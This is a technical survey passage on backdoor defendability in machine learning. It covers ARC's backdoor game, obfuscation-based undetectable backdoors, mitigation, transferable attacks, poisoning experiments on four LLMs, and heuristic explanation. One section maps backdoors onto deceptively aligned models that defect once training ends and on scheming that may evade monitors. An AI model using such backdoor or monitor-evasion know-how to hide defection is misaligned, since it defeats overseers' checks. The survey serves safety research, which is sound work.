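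Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender holds the same vote as before but uses the learner in place of the slow predictor. Suppose it wants to lose at most 1% of games. It sets α and β to 1/1,200 each, so a learned hypothesis mislabels a random input with probability at most 1/600. If the learner needs 100,000 examples for this, then an ε below 1 in 500,000 ensures that at most a fifth of the samples contain an input on which f and f\* disagree. With 922 votes, the defender loses at most 0.5% of games to prediction errors and slightly less than another 0.5% to contaminated samples. In the general proof, the polynomial p is chosen so that ε is always small enough for the learner's sample size.

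### Defence where learning fails

The converse is false, at least in the **random oracle model**. In this model, every program can query an oracle that returns a random bit for each new query and the same bit whenever that query is repeated. Christiano and colleagues build a class with one function for each n-bit key K. To evaluate the function on x, a program queries the oracle on K followed by x.

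With n = 20, the class contains about a million functions on about a million inputs, and almost certainly every pair of functions disagrees on at least 49% of the inputs. If D is uniform, the attacker therefore has no valid backdoor unless ε is very large, and the defender wins by always accepting. Other distributions don't help the attacker much. If D puts its weight on a few inputs, changing the output on any one of them makes the disagreement exceed ε. When the weight is spread over many inputs, two functions still disagree on roughly half of it.

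A learner does not have this advantage. In 1.5^20 steps, or about 3,300, it can write down fewer than 2^3,326 hypotheses. A hypothesis fixed before the oracle's answers has a chance of at most e^(−131,072) of agreeing with f on three-quarters of the inputs, so almost certainly none of them does. A hypothesis that consults the oracle could match f exactly by using its key, but the learner would first have to find that key among 2^n candidates, and it can use the examples only to test one candidate at a time.

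Without an oracle, the same argument works if the functions take their values from a fixed table of random bits. But the table is exponentially large, so the functions may no longer be quick to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, then so does an example that is quick to evaluate. The natural candidate replaces the oracle with a pseudorandom function. However, the guarantee of pseudorandomness only covers keys chosen at random, and here the attacker chooses the keys. Some pairs of keys might give nearly identical functions. Christiano and colleagues think this obstacle might not be too hard to overcome.

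Christiano and colleagues modify the class so that the attacker has a legal move, because calling a class defendable when the attacker has none may seem like cheating. They let each function make one exception, returning a chosen bit on one chosen input. Under the uniform distribution, the attacker can now always install a valid backdoor by making the trigger the exception. The defender reads the function's description and rejects the input it is given if that input is the exception. Learning remains infeasible because changing one output does not make a random function easier to predict.

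### A backdoor that no efficient defender can see

The defender wins that game because the exception is written openly in the function's description, but an attacker with access to obfuscation can hide it. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and ARC considers such circuits essentially as expressive as neural networks.

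The attack uses a **puncturable pseudorandom function**. The owner of the key K can produce a punctured key for any chosen input. Anyone with the punctured key can compute the function on every other input, but cannot efficiently distinguish its value at the chosen input from a coin toss. Cryptographers can build such functions from one-way functions.

Let C be the circuit that computes this function with a random key K, and let D be uniform. The attacker uses an obfuscated copy of C as its original function f. When the trigger x\* arrives, the attacker writes a circuit that returns a stored bit, the opposite of C(x\*), on x\* and uses the punctured key to compute C on every other input. The attacker obfuscates this circuit to get f\*, which differs from f on one input out of 2^n.

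A hybrid argument proves that no efficient defender can detect this. It uses an intermediate circuit g, built exactly like f\* except that the stored bit is correct, and proceeds through a sequence of steps, each computationally indistinguishable from the next.

1. **f with a random input x.** This is what the defender receives on heads. The next pair has exactly the same distribution, because the attacker chose f before the challenger drew x\*.
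2. **f with the trigger x\*.** The circuits f and g compute the same function by different means, and the obfuscator hides which means the attacker used.
3. **g with the trigger x\*.** The circuits g and f\* differ only in the stored bit. Suppose a defender could tell them apart. Somebody with the punctured key, x\* and a bit that is either C(x\*) or a coin toss could store that bit in a circuit, obfuscate it and ask the defender. The defender's answers would distinguish the true bit from a coin toss, which the puncturable function rules out.
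4. **f\* with the trigger x\*.** This is what the defender receives on tails.

So an efficient defender can tell heads from tails only negligibly better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited time could use the vote from the previous section, which loses with probability below 10^−22 if n is 100 and the class has a VC dimension of a million. The circuit therefore contains all the information needed to recognise the trigger, but no efficient defender can extract it.

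The attacker, by contrast, needs only polynomial time to generate a key, puncture it and run the obfuscator. The assumptions are also fairly conservative by cryptographic standards. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator from hardness assumptions that researchers had already studied closely.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

The theorem applies only to classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, and decision trees are much simpler. A decision tree over n-bit inputs tests one bit at a time, starting at the root and going left or right depending on the bit, until it reaches a leaf labelled 0 or 1. For uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

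The defender follows the input down the tree and counts how many different bits the tree tests on the way. The defender rejects the input if this number, the depth of the leaf, is too large. The idea is that a tree has to test many bits to single out one rare input.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2^−20, and a given deeper leaf with even lower probability. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the probability that a random input reaches one and causes a false alarm on heads is at most 1,000/2^20, or just under 0.1%.

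On tails, suppose the trigger x\* reaches a leaf of depth a in the original tree and a leaf of depth b in the backdoored tree. Any input that agrees with x\* on every bit tested along the two paths reaches the same two leaves. There are at most a + b of these bits, so at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs reach both leaves, and the two trees disagree on all of them. A valid backdoor therefore requires 2^−(a+b) ≤ ε.

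If ε is 2^−40, about one in a trillion, then a + b is at least 40, so at least one of the two leaves has depth 20 or more. The leaf in the original tree is very unlikely to be that deep, because the attacker chose that tree before seeing the random trigger. So b is at least 20 in more than 99.9% of cases, and the defender rejects.

In general, for trees with s leaves, the defender rejects when 2^−depth is at most δ/s, and the proof requires ε to be below δ²/s². The vote works with a larger ε, on the order of δ/d, where d is the VC dimension, so the depth check is faster but requires a stricter limit on the attacker. The proof also requires the bits to be independent, because under other distributions two paths could each be fairly common and still almost never occur together.

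A defender could also use learning to defend this class, though with more computation. Christiano and colleagues don't know of an efficient algorithm that learns polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples. Efficient algorithms do exist if the learner can get the tree's output on inputs it chooses, which a defender can do because it has the tree. But these algorithms generally have to evaluate the tree a number of times that grows at least linearly with n, whereas the depth check evaluates it once, on the input in question.

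### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check **mechanistic** because it uses how the tree computed its output. The vote instead relies on the suspect function's behaviour on other inputs. The mechanistic defender never needs to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what it has seen.

One might try to extend the check to Boolean formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds into only one other gate. The defender could look at the inputs each gate receives and reject if some gate receives a combination that a random input would almost never produce. Thomas Read found a backdoor that this check misses. With four variables, the original formula is

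x4 x3,

where writing variables side by side means AND, and the backdoored formula is

((x1 OR x4 x2) x2 OR x4 x3) x3.

The second, backdoored formula expands to x1 x2 x3 OR x4 x3. It differs from the original only on the input 1110, where it returns 1 instead of 0.

The same construction works for any n, and the two formulas then disagree on one input in 2^n, or about one in a trillion with 40 variables. Yet on a random input, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of input values with probability at least 1/8, so nothing unusual happens at any gate when the trigger arrives. In the multiplied-out version, one part of the formula requires the first n − 1 variables all to be 1, which has probability 1/2^(n−1) on a random input, so a check of that version would catch the backdoor immediately.

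Read's example has a fixed trigger, while the game draws one at random. But an attacker can build a similar formula for any trigger whose last two bits are 1 and 0, which is a quarter of all inputs, by negating some of the first n − 2 variables. A defender that checks for rare gate inputs would accept all of these formulas, so it would lose at least one game in eight.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before checking it. The right rewriting is obvious here, but in general multiplying out a formula can make it exponentially longer. The attacker can also obfuscate on a small scale, without any cryptography, by choosing a form whose revealing version is hard to find.

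The paper's main open problem, Question 7.1, was whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. Kearns and Valiant had shown that no efficient algorithm can learn this class if it is hard to recover a number from its cube modulo a product of two large primes. A positive answer would therefore give the first natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The obfuscation theorem doesn't settle the question, because an obfuscated circuit may be too deep to belong to the class.

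### The analogy with deceptive alignment

In the analogy that led ARC to this game, a deceptively aligned model performs well on its training objective unless it detects clues that training is over. ARC calls an input that contains such clues a defection trigger.

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
| --- | --- |
| Original function f | A robustly aligned model, which would behave well even outside training |
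| Backdoored function f\* | A deceptively aligned model |
| Distribution D | The inputs used in training |
| Trigger x\* | A defection trigger |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Defender | A monitor that checks inputs while the model is in use |

Some parts of the game correspond well to the real alignment problem. Developers can monitor a model at run time, so it is reasonable to show the defender an input. In reality, no adversary chooses the aligned model or the training inputs, but letting the attacker choose them only makes the defender's task harder.

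We can also expect ε to be small, because training would have corrected the deceptive model if it often differed from the aligned one on training inputs. ARC assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and hence roughly to the VC dimension d. A disagreement rate well above 1/d would then show up repeatedly in training, so ε should be small compared with 1/d, as the vote requires. The constants don't quite match, however. If a billion-parameter network were trained on a billion examples, an ε of one in a billion would produce about one disagreement during training, but that ε is still about 30 times too large for the vote's guarantee.

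Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a random trigger is the weak point. A deceptive model chooses which inputs to defect on by reasoning about whether it is still in training. Those inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the vote's guarantee does not cover them.

Relearning may also produce additional deceptive models, because it trains new models and the worry about deceptive alignment is that ordinary training produces it. Christiano and colleagues concede that the vote may rely on this flaw in their analogy. Sampling a nearby function, the alternative defence from the previous section, also works by replacing a strange function with a more normal one. ARC points out that deception might count as normal, because planning towards long-term goals may be a deeper and more general strategy than the behaviour developers want. Methods that favour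 simple or general functions could then favour deceptive models. Christiano and colleagues still have some hope that sampling a nearby function could detect odd behaviour already present in the original function.

Mechanistic defences might transfer better. If a monitor could identify the part of the model that detects whether the model is in training, it would not matter how the trigger arose. Christiano and colleagues hope that this mechanism is active on the trigger but inactive on most other inputs, like a deep leaf in a decision tree.

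David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, disputes this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay on detecting when a model produces its usual outputs for unusual reasons. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and it defects when defecting helps more. Its reason is the same both times, so a monitor that compares reasons may miss the defection. A monitor with a narrower notion of a reason might catch it, but might also flag harmless inputs that are merely unfamiliar. Matolcsi doesn't rule out a notion that avoids both problems, but he has never understood why ARC expects one to exist.

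This objection is hard to assess because nobody has specified the detector. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by an ARC researcher, describes the project as mostly set aside for now and says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. The backdoor game avoids that difficulty by defining an anomaly as a disagreement between two functions, but a real deceptive model comes with no second function to compare it with.

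### Obfuscation without a cryptographer

The attacker in the obfuscation theorem punctures a pseudorandom function and obfuscates the result. Gradient descent is very unlikely to do anything so precise, so the theorem may be irrelevant to trained models.

ARC replies that a network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers have worked hard to reverse-engineer trained networks and still understand little of what most of them compute. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem, which rules out every efficient tool. A network can be hard for people to read only because they haven't found the right tools yet.

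ARC also sees a way around the theorem. In a talk on the paper, Jacob Hilton of ARC pointed out that a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could win easily, by using the full key K to compute C on the input and rejecting if the suspect function gave a different answer. For a deceptive model, the corresponding information might lie in the training data and the successive versions of the model, so Hilton suggested studying models during training to see when something like a backdoor appears. In its later account, ARC similarly considers analyzing finished weights hopeless in the worst case if somebody can obfuscate them, and proposes recording new structure as training adds it.

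The comparison with the secret key is inexact. The key is useful because it lets the defender recompute the original function, but training that produces a deceptive model may never compute the aligned model, so the training record might contain no equivalent of K. The record could still show how the deceptive behaviour developed, but the theorem gives no reason to think this would be enough.

### Changing the rules

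ARC proposed four changes to the game that would replace the random trigger with some other restriction on the attacker, or give the defender more information.

1. **The original function comes from a dataset.** An algorithm learns f from data, so the attacker cannot choose it freely. If the attacker may also alter part of the dataset, this becomes the data-poisoning game from which the vote came.
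2. **The trigger satisfies a costly predicate.** The attacker may choose any trigger that passes some formal test, but the test is expensive to carry out. This comes closer to a model that has to reason carefully to decide whether training is over.
3. **The attacker has a limited computational budget.** The limit would have to be tight. The attacker in the obfuscation theorem already runs in polynomial time, so merely restricting attackers to polynomial time would leave the theorem intact.
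4. **The attacker's computation is visible.** The defender receives a record of how the attacker produced the function, as developers can observe training.

The fourth change is the most relevant to deceptive alignment, but it needs more careful rules. In the current game, the attacker chooses f before f\*, so a complete record would include f, and the defender could win every time by comparing the two functions on its input. The new game would be informative only if the attacker produced the backdoored function without writing down the original.

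## Backdoor games defined by other researchers

In the defendability game, the attacker chooses the original function and the input distribution, but the trigger is random. Someone worried about a targeted attack would want a game in which the attacker also chooses the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) defined such a game at about the same time in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*.

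### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The seller has hidden a whitelist in the model, so returns from certain people always pass. The attacker picks the people on the list, but doesn't control the population of tax returns or which ones are fraudulent.

The defender doesn't try to find out whether there is a whitelist. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The technique comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, you pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the results. The chance that any of the three calls goes wrong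 is at most 45%, so the most common answer over many choices of u is almost certainly right, whether or not the program makes a mistake on x and y themselves.

A mitigator is an algorithm that can query the suspect function on any input and draw random inputs with honest labels. A **global mitigator** outputs an entire clean model. A **local mitigator** takes one input x\* and outputs only the label for x\*, which can be much more efficient.

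The security definition covers a stated family of populations, where a population is a distribution over labelled inputs. Each population must have an ideal distribution over models, fixed before the attacker chooses the suspect function f. If f has an error rate of at most ε₀, the mitigator's output must have an error rate of at most ε₁ and be nearly the same as a draw from the ideal distribution. Since the ideal distribution does not depend on f, the attacker has almost no influence on the output. The defender can check the error rate of f with about 1/ε₀² honest samples, so it only has to assume that the population belongs to the family.

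| | Defendability | Mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input distribution and true function | The attacker chooses them | Nature chooses them |
| Input to classify | Random | The attacker chooses it |
| True labels | Match a function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
| Honest labelled samples | None | Available, and some methods use them |
| Access to the suspect function | Full description | Queries only |
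| Defender's goal | Recognise the trigger, and so recover the original label | Produce a label that hardly depends on what the attacker did |

The last row shows the largest difference. A clean model may still pass a fraudulent return, but only through the kind of mistake an honestly trained model would make.

### Querying other points on a line

The local mitigator for near-linear functions works on inputs drawn uniformly from a convex region of n-dimensional space. The true labels are very close to a linear function on all but perhaps a small fraction of inputs. The suspect function f is equally accurate on nearly all inputs but may be badly wrong at x\*.

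Goldwasser and colleagues use a different method from the one for addition, which would involve querying f at a random point u and at x\* − u, then adding the answers. That method could fail here because x\* − u depends on x\*, which the attacker chose. f may be wrong at x\* − u too, and the point may even lie outside the region.

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a second point x′ on the segment that runs from x\* through x to the boundary, with the distances weighted so that x′ is also uniform over the region.
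3. Query f at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x\*.
4. Repeat with fresh points and take the median.

Each query, taken by itself, is a uniformly random input, so f is rarely wrong on it, whatever x\* is. The median removes the effect of the few rounds that query a corrupted input.

The weighting in the second step matters because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary. If x\* is the centre of a ball, a uniformly random point of the ball is within half a radius of x\* with probability 2^−n, while a uniformly random point on the segment is that close half the time. In 100 dimensions, x and x′ are typically about 99% of the way to the boundary, so they are close together and far from x\*, which magnifies errors. If their distances from x\* are 0.99 and 0.98, an error of 0.001 in one answer can move the prediction at x\* by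 about 0.1.

The theorem guarantees a final error of at most δ if f is accurate to within δ/20n on nearly all inputs. The number of queries does not grow with n and the defender needs no honest samples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n samples. The attacker can still place the answer anywhere within δ of the ideal one. A refined version estimates this bias from honest samples and subtracts it, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious. For polynomials of degree d, the same approach uses d + 1 points on a line, and the error grows by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d.

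The global mitigator applies to functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain bits are set. Suppose every parity in the true function has a weight of at least τ. If the suspect function is accurate enough, its weights are within τ/3 of the true ones, so the parities with weights above τ/2 are exactly those in the true function, whatever the attacker did. The defender finds these parities by querying the suspect function, then estimates their true weights from honest samples. For decision trees of depth log n, this takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random samples alone.

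### Why mitigation needs a simple truth

A mitigator is only worth using if it uses fewer resources than training a new model from honest samples. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that no mitigator that works through queries can achieve this for every input distribution.

Suppose some mitigator worked for every distribution, and that f is honest and gives the true labels. A learner without access to f could collect a large labelled sample and run the mitigator as if that sample were the whole population. Since the learner knows every label in the sample, it can answer the mitigator's queries itself. The resulting model is accurate on the sample, and therefore on the real population if the sample is large enough. Access to f therefore gives the mitigator essentially no advantage over this learner. The argument fails if the mitigator only has to work for uniformly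 distributed inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform.

The mitigator never reads the model's description, so obfuscating it does not help the attacker in this game. The outcome depends on how much the labels of other inputs reveal about the label of x\*. In the attack on circuits from the previous section, the original function is pseudorandom, so an efficient defender learns nothing useful about the label of x\* from the other labels.

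The mitigation game avoids the random trigger, which was the weak point in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. But its positive results cover only populations with known, simple structure, and nobody has shown that the tasks we would give an advanced AI system have such structure.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

A model that its owner trained honestly can also be vulnerable. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines three games between Alice and Bob, who are circuits of limited size. They play on a learning task, which specifies how nature draws an input distribution and the true labels, with a target error rate of ε.

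| Scheme | Moves | What the scheme must achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | Alice sends a model and a batch of inputs, and Bob labels the batch | Every Bob within a size limit mislabels more than 2ε of the batch and cannot tell it from ordinary inputs, but someone with Alice's resources who trains independently can label it well |
| Adversarial defence | Bob sends a model, Alice replies with a batch, and Bob may flag it | Bob does not flag ordinary batches, but flags any batch on which his model's error exceeds 7ε |
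| Transferable attack | Alice sends a batch without seeing a model, and Bob labels it | Every Bob within a size limit mislabels more than 2ε of the batch and cannot tell it from ordinary inputs |

A watermark of this kind is a backdoor with a respectable purpose, because errors on Alice's batch are evidence that Bob copied her model.

The main theorem is that every learnable classification task has at least one of the three. If circuits of size S can learn the task, then there is a watermark or a defence that a player of size about S can use against opponents of size about √S, or else a transferable attack of size S that works against defenders of size S. (Strictly, this holds for many input lengths and not for all of them.)

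The proof uses a game between circuits that plant watermarks and circuits that try to remove them. If Bob has a good strategy for removing watermarks, he can turn it into a defence by publishing an ordinary model and running the strategy on each batch Alice sends. He flags the batch if the strategy detects an attack or its outputs often differ from his model's. If Bob has no good strategy, Alice can produce batches that fool every Bob limited to small circuits. These batches give a watermark if someone with more resources can label them by training independently, and a transferable attack if nobody can.

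Głuch and colleagues also show that transferable attacks exist. In their task, a hidden line through the centre of a circle separates points labelled 0 from points labelled 1. Half of the inputs are visible points, and the rest are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on data without decrypting it. With ε = 0.01, Alice uses a few hundred examples to find the line to within about 1%, then sends an encrypted point from that narrow region. Bob may use about 10,000 steps, enough to reduce his error on ordinary inputs to about 0.1%. But his remaining mistakes are concentrated near the line, so he mislabels about 10% of Alice's encrypted points, or 5% of all the inputs she sends. Because the points are encrypted, he can't tell that they are all near the line.

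Głuch and colleagues call their definitions and the defendability game "a priori incomparable". Under their definitions, the attacker can't control the input distribution, which makes defence easier than in the defendability game, but can choose the inputs, which makes it harder. Some results are similar in both settings. The defender can withstand attackers with unlimited computing power when the VC dimension is bounded, and cryptography provides tasks where defence fails.

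### When one side has more compute

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a successor paper, removes watermarks from the theorem. In its current version, every classification task that circuits of size about √S can learn has either a transferable attack of size S against defenders smaller than √S or a defence of size S against attackers smaller than √S.

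If no transferable attack exists, each attacker loses to some defender, but different attackers may lose to different defenders. An adversarial defence has to be a single defender that beats every attacker, so its existence does not follow immediately. The proof obtains this defender using von Neumann's min-max theorem, which guarantees that if every random mixture of attackers loses to some defender, one random mixture of defenders beats every attacker.

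The mixture also makes the winning side larger. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits of size s, and a good mixture needs a number of them proportional to the logarithm of that count, which is s log s. A circuit containing the whole mixture therefore has size about s² log s.

The guarantees are stronger than before but still weak. With one choice of parameters, the theorem gives either an attack on which every small defender errs at least 21% of the time, or a defence that limits every small attacker to at most 54% errors unless the attacker changes the rate of flagged inputs by at least 0.1 percentage points. The 54% limit is weak because random guessing on yes-no questions gives only 50% errors. A different choice lowers the 54% to 25%, but then the change in the flag rate may be as small as 0.005 percentage points, which a defender could detect only over a very large number of inputs.

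Gluch and colleagues also replace fully homomorphic encryption with ordinary public-key encryption in the example of a transferable attack. A natural input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a learner can copy the visible one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays a second random bit, so every efficient defender is wrong about half the time and cannot tell that the input is unusual.

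The theorem does not extend to all generative tasks. The defence in the proof treats a disagreement between two answers as a sign of error, but a question in a generative task can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the stronger side's advantage is somewhat less than quadratic.

In this task, every input has a level, and reaching level ℓ takes about ℓ steps of computation that must be done in sequence. A valid answer to an input of level ℓ is another input of level at least ℓ + √ℓ. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

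An attacker can feed a published model its own answers. If each answer raises the level by the minimum, about 2,000 answers raise it from 1 to 1,000,000. A model that was trained with about a million steps and answers each question quickly must eventually give an invalid answer. The attacker can do this with inputs encrypted under a key it knows, and so find a question that the model gets wrong and whose level the defender cannot see.

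A defender that computes after receiving the question can withstand this by running about 1,000 further steps on the encrypted input, which is enough to produce a valid answer. So the task has an active defence even though no published model is safe. There is no transferable attack either, because this defender also beats attackers that never see a model. The proof requires several advanced cryptographic assumptions and a task built for the purpose, but it is formal evidence that computation at run time can provide protection that training cannot.

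### Poisoning as a form of learning

The attacker in the defendability game can write any function in the class, including an obfuscated one. Many real attackers can only add examples to somebody's training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this is a serious restriction.

Kaneko uses the term *verifier*, written V, for the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Installation is *poisoning-based* if V affects training only through the labels of a random sample of inputs. The network's architecture, starting weights and training randomness must be independent of V. The attacker may choose the input distribution with V in mind, but training and evaluation must use the same distribution. Installation succeeds if the trained model almost always responds to triggers and rarely responds to other inputs.

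A backdoor has *cryptographic asymmetry* if an attacker can install it this way in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time defender with polynomially many labelled examples has only a negligible chance of reconstructing V to some fixed accuracy.

Kaneko's proof that this is impossible is a short reduction.

1. Let Train be the attacker's procedure, which turns a labelled sample into a backdoored model.
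2. The defender runs Train on its own labelled sample of the same size.
3. To classify a new input, the defender gives it to the resulting model and checks whether the backdoor activates.
4. This classifier is wrong about V exactly as often as the backdoor malfunctions. If the backdoor works, the defender has therefore reconstructed V.

Poisoning therefore cannot install a verifier that is hard to learn, since installing it would be an efficient way to learn it. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is in the model's prompt, and otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

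The proof follows almost directly from the definition of poisoning and the fact that Train is a learning algorithm. When triggers are rare, a claim of asymmetry is too easy to refute under the definition, because a defender that never recognises a trigger is still right about most inputs. The reduction avoids this problem by preserving the error rate on triggers separately.

### Experiments on four language models

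Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, giving the attacker and defender the same amount of data. The attacker fine-tuned a model to output a fixed phrase when the input was a trigger. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy verifier checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard verifier multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives the score ranges across the four models with 10,000 training triggers, where guessing would score 0.5.

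| Verifier | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

For the easy verifier, both players scored near 0.5 with 10 triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew. For the hard one, neither improved at any sample size. The last column shows that the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only a fixed list of secret triggers, but it does not count as installing the verifier.

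The second experiment used triggers that had to contain all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. The amounts of data that the attacker and the defender needed to reach 5% error grew together and never differed by more than one step on a scale from 30 to 10,000 examples. The third experiment used three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice. The attacker scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender scored 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

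The defender in these tests starts with labelled triggers, which a real defender may find very hard to obtain. Kaneko measured part of this difficulty by using an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. With up to two strings, the resulting labels were as useful as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

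The theorem also covers only reconstructing V, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The hard verifier is hard for gradient-based training, but with only 16 numbers it is far too small to be cryptographically secure.

For deceptive alignment, the result gives some reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce an obfuscated backdoor like the one in the previous section. This evidence is limited because nobody labels the inputs on which a deceptive model will defect. The model would have to work out for itself when to defect, and the defender would have no labelled examples from which to learn the rule.

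### Who has used the defendability game

All four papers cite Christiano and colleagues, but none proves anything new about which classes are defendable. *Oblivious Defense* explains how the two games differ and proves a simpler counterpart of the obfuscation result, for defenders that can only make queries. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* compares them in a paragraph, and its successor mentions the game in one sentence of background. Kaneko uses the game most, contrasting an attacker who writes the function directly with one who can only supply labels.

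A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no paper that reuses the definition to prove a theorem, proves the conjecture that one-way functions yield a class that is defendable but not learnable, or answers the question about circuits of logarithmic depth. The search did not cover forums or citation indexes, so it may have missed such work.

Two of the four rule changes that ARC proposed closely resemble rules in these games. Kaneko's attacker acts only through a dataset, and the players in the transferable-attack games have strict limits on computation. But neither line of work presents its game as a version of ARC's.

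Later papers have studied the same question as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the 2022 paper that led ARC to let its defender wait for an input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions and credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing it. Someone who doesn't know the backdoor can efficiently find altered inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. The 2026 paper adds a measure of a backdoor's strength relative to what an outsider could do without it, and gives a construction whose strength is provably exponentially large.

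## Heuristic explanation: estimates that must withstand selected arguments

The depth check for decision trees works because the shape of a tree gives the probability that a random input reaches a particular leaf. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a large neural network. Running the network on samples can miss rare behaviour and doesn't explain the behaviour it does find. A proof would have to rule out every possible coincidence among the network's parts, and a short proof may not exist. ARC has looked for a formal explanation of a model's behaviour that is weaker than a proof but that nobody can bias towards a conclusion they choose.

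Obfuscation shows how sampling differs from explaining. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. A thousand random inputs still give a thousand 1s. But under the assumptions of the obfuscation theorem for backdoors, no efficient test can tell this circuit from an obfuscated one that outputs 0 on a single hidden input, so nobody can efficiently prove that it always outputs 1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) take this as a sign, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, that a proof has to find structure that sampling doesn't reveal. They wanted arguments that find such structure without the certainty of a proof.

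### Independent until shown otherwise

Heuristic explanation starts from the **presumption of independence**, number theorists' habit of treating events as independent when they know of no connection between them. Take twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, but nobody can calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. If we presume the two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities and predict about N/(ln N)² pairs.

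Further arguments can revise the prediction. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1, until we consider that one of the two numbers must be even. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

Revisions can be much larger. If we treat cubes as scattered at random among the whole numbers, a³ + b³ = c³ should almost certainly have solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, similar reasoning predicts infinitely many but very sparse solutions. Euler conjectured that there were none, which Noam Elkies disproved in 1988.

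Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition nobody can check how often equally convincing arguments support false claims.

### What an estimator should do

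A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof is valid. A **heuristic estimator** G takes an expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a number G(Y | Π), its best estimate of Y given those arguments. Like the proof checker, it does not have to find the arguments.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should value each at 4.5 and return 90. Given a proof that the digit for √101 is 5, it should return 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings the estimate back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

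The 2022 paper asks for six properties.

| Property | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X is at least 0 can become an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments arrive |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged |
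| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They could state the property about irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence only informally. Both would need exact definitions before anyone could prove that the six properties are compatible or that they conflict.

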